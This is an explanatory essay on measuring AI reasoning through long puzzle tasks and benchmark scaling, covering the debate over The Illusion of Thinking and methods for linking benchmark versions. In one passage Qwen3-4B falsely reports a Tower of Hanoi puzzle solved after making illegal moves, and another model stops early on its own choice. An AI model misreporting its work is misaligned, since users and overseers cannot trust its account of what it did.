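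Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length *H* at which a model succeeds half the time:

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln r} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-r}$$

This gives 69 steps for *r* = 0.99 and 693 for *r* = 0.999, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Reporting *H* instead of a percentage avoids a fixed ceiling and can separate models that score alike on short questions. In one test, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If those are the lengths at which half of attempts succeed, the formula implies one error in about 3,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 620 for Claude. It would take roughly 4,600 single-step questions to tell the two apart.

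The task was deliberately simple. The model gets a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, then a list of words, and has to add their numbers to a running total. It doesn't need to plan. A longer list makes the task harder, but it mostly tests whether the model can avoid slips, which is a different skill from finding a solution. Avoiding slips matters for a model that has to process 2,000 invoices, and Sinha and colleagues argue that much of a model's economic value may lie in this skill.

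Real models don't have a constant *r*. When Qwen3-32B had to give each new total without writing out its reasoning, it was nearly perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were free of errors after 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be above 4% per step to produce that decline. Sinha and colleagues traced part of the decline to the model's own mistakes. Accuracy on later turns fell as they planted a larger share of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Models that reasoned in writing before answering didn't show this effect.

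Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple formula fits poorly. They propose that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that picks out which earlier text to use, and produce a wrong token only when they pass a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *ε* and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions, it reduces to

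$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(\varepsilon c^2)}$$

where *c* is the length of the task. If both formulas give 50% at 100 steps, the simple one gives 71% at 50 steps and 25% at 200, while this one gives 94% and 16%. Accuracy can therefore stay high for a while and then drop steeply, even if the model is doing the same thing at every length.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to draw conclusions from such a drop. Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line must swap places, which takes (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves with *n* pieces of each colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may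 be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once each puzzle passed a certain size, and near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

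Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. One objection was that the models ran out of output tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a complete list for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13. The first version of the comment put the maximum number of disks much lower because it wrongly assumed that the models rewrote the whole list at every step. After correcting this, Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before nine disks, well below the maximum, and suggested that they had chosen to stop early. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

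Running out of space can't be the whole explanation. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that, with eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move within the first 50 of 255 moves, long before they ran out of space.

But a constant error rate would also produce early mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, which implies that it got each move right about 99.3% of the time. At the same rate, it would solve nine disks, which take 511 moves, only 3% of the time, and there would be a 43% chance of all 25 attempts failing. A constant error rate could therefore explain R1's fall to zero at nine disks without any sudden loss of ability.

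The simple formula doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. A taller tower may make each move harder as well as adding moves. Shojaee and colleagues also had R1 always choose its most likely token, and it still failed at eight disks. They infer that random sampling isn't the main cause of failure. This is weak evidence, because there is only one standard eight-disk puzzle, and without randomness every attempt at it should come out almost the same. A model can also have a steady error rate across many moves without random sampling.

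### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Giving the models an algorithm didn't help, which Shojaee and colleagues found especially surprising. For the Tower of Hanoi, the most likely reason is that the models had already learned it. Lawsen prompted several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than a list of moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Since the program is a textbook example, this shows that the models had learned the method, but not that they could invent or follow it.

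The paper's appendix gives a search algorithm for Checker Jumping that tries moves and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to do the whole search in writing. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the same two puzzles, supplies the optimal strategy for both, which tests execution alone more cleanly.

Raju and Netrapalli gave their models a simpler rule for the Tower of Hanoi, in which the position of the last 1 in the move's binary number shows which disk to move. Move 6 is 110, whose last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. They also shuffled the disks' labels so the models couldn't copy a memorised list. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, and their error formula fitted the decline. This is good evidence that models can fail on long lists without failing at planning. The evidence for their particular mechanism is weaker,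 because the formula fitted about as well with a different assumption about how errors build up, and it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

By the same rule, the smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn. Srivastava and colleagues reproduce a seven-disk attempt in which the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves and then, on move 23, put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued with illegal moves and reported the puzzle solved after 63 moves, although it needs 127. Because the first 22 moves followed the pattern, this looks like an undetected slip.

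The River Crossing results are harder to dismiss as slips. Lawsen noticed that the puzzles with six or more pairs couldn't be solved with a boat that held only three people, and that the models got zero for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those puzzles. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings, and typically broke a rule by the fourth. It almost always got 31 moves right in the Tower of Hanoi, so the number of steps can't explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the model did much worse on a kind of item that was less familiar to it.

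*beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises the paper for choosing a grander explanation over mundane ones. This criticism seems right about the Tower of Hanoi but less so about River Crossing.

### Later tests of the same puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of long outputs. The model still struggled with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the moves, they did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but without making progress. Each setting had only 10 trials.

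On River Crossing, Gemini solved the three-pair puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easy once one sees that two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so that every actor stays with their own agent. Repeating this takes 197 crossings. With three seats, the pairs have to split up, and most ways of splitting them break a rule. The number of pairs is therefore a poor parameter for setting difficulty, whereas removing a seat changes the reasoning required.

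The Tower of Hanoi has since lost its headroom in a different way. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. It asks a language model for one move at a time, with only the information needed for that move, and repeats the question until one answer is *k* votes ahead. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one,

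$$\text{chance of choosing the right move} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-r}{r}\right)^k}$$

With *r* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the chance of getting every move right is about 34%. With a lead of four, it is 99%. Small models without special reasoning training were good enough. The designers had already decided how to divide up the work, so the result doesn't show that the models could plan it. But making each step more reliable can raise scores on a very long puzzle until there is no room left to improve, even if the model reasons no better.

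Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They report declines that often exceed 50% beyond a threshold that differs between tasks. They hypothesize that a model with a real algorithm should decline gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse abruptly. The simple formula, which they also use, undermines this hypothesis, because even a constant error rate per move produces a decline that looks abrupt when plotted against the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve eight disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks 2% of the time.

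The collapse point is defined as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest, so any declining curve has one, however gentle the decline. To show that harder items test something new, researchers would have to change the difficulty of the decisions while keeping the number of steps the same, or check whether errors per step rise once a puzzle passes a certain size.

### The limit set by the solver

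A generator can use only questions whose answers a program can compute or check, which rules out many questions. For example, no program can reliably judge whether an argument is fair or whether a treatment is worth its side effects for a particular patient. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles cover a narrow part of reasoning and that step-by-step checking may be impossible in less structured subjects.

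Some subjects that seem to qualify may do so only after being simplified. In KUMO's medical games, a test result conclusively rules out certain diseases, whereas a real result usually makes a disease more or less likely. The designers could add probabilities, and a program could still calculate the answer. But it could calculate how a doctor should weigh a patient's vague account of the symptoms against a test that often gives false alarms only if somebody first put numbers on both.

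The solver can also limit how far difficulty can rise. KUMO's solver finds the fewest actions needed by storing a result for each combination of remaining candidates and unused actions. An easy game, with four candidates and six actions, has at most 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. A hard game has up to 268 million, and a game with 20 candidates and 30 actions would have up to 10<sup>15</sup>. The generator could still check a player's final answer in a game that large, but it might no longer be able to measure how efficiently the player reached it.

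Problems that are easier to check than to solve, such as formal proofs and programming tasks, leave more room for future-proofing. The quality of the benchmark then depends on the checker, and SWE-bench Verified showed how easily a test suite can reject correct work. Even a simple puzzle can have a faulty checker. In Checker Jumping, a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour, but the checking procedure that Utsho and colleagues publish requires only that the middle square is occupied. Lawsen found that the instructions and the simulator for Blocks World in *The Illusion of Thinking* did not match. The instructions he quotes require the fewest moves, but the simulator accepts any valid solution, so a model that followed the instructions faced a much harder problem than the one the simulator marked. The instructions in the revised paper require only a sequence of moves that reaches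 the goal.

Developers can train models with the same programs that mark generated benchmarks, so these benchmarks probably concentrate on the kinds of reasoning that are improving fastest. Rising scores on them may overstate progress on questions that no program can mark.

### Comparing one version with the next

Once a benchmark's owner has raised its difficulty, a score of 70% no longer means what it did. Exam boards deal with this by including some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both the old and new versions of a test. Suppose an old model scores 60% on 100 anchor items and 70% on the rest of version 1, while a new model scores 75% on the anchor items and 70% on the rest of version 2. The new model did better on the shared questions but only as well on the others, so the rest of version 2 must be harder than the rest of version 1.

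To estimate how much harder version 2 is, testers can convert each score *s* to log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). On the anchors, the new model leads by 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69. Since the two models did equally well on the remaining items, those in version 2 are harder by 0.69. The old model's 70% on version 1 corresponds to 0.85, so its expected result on version 2 is 0.85 − 0.69 = 0.16, or about 54%. With only 100 anchors, though, sampling error alone could put this estimate anywhere from about 39% to 68%.

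Anchor items also have to stay unchanged, which gives them time to leak. A generator partly solves this problem. Its owner can fix one difficulty setting and draw new instances at that setting for every version, so nobody can memorise the answers in advance. But scores from different versions stop being comparable if the new instances happen to be harder, as those with larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic were, or if later models have been trained on the generator's output.

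Versions can also share models instead of items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date on a rescaled version of the same measure. For model *m* and benchmark *b*, they assume that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

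Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α<sub>b</sub>* is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers choose the values that best reproduce the known scores. Because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, they fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

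The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and test. Each model must have results on at least four tests, but not on all of them. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

A link of this kind works only if some models score well away from both 0% and 100% on each benchmark. On WinoGrande alone, one extra percentage point would raise GPT-5's estimated capability by 0.17 units, compared with 0.04 for a model scoring 50%. The top ten models are separated by only 0.2 units. Scores near 0% cause the same problem, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, on which few models had done well. In March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, no such method could have measured how much harder that test was than ARC-AGI-2.

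The equation also assumes that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If most of the models that link two versions came from one company, their shared strengths and weaknesses could look like a change in difficulty. The equation has no term for contamination either. Ho and colleagues note in a summary for general readers that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it overall. The resulting gain can only appear in the equation as higher capability or an easier test.

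The researchers checked their scale against METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The scale's capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data, so combining tests does seem to help. However, both measures rise as newer models come out, which made a fairly strong correlation likely anyway. A stricter check would test whether the scale can predict which of two models released in the same month has the longer time horizon.
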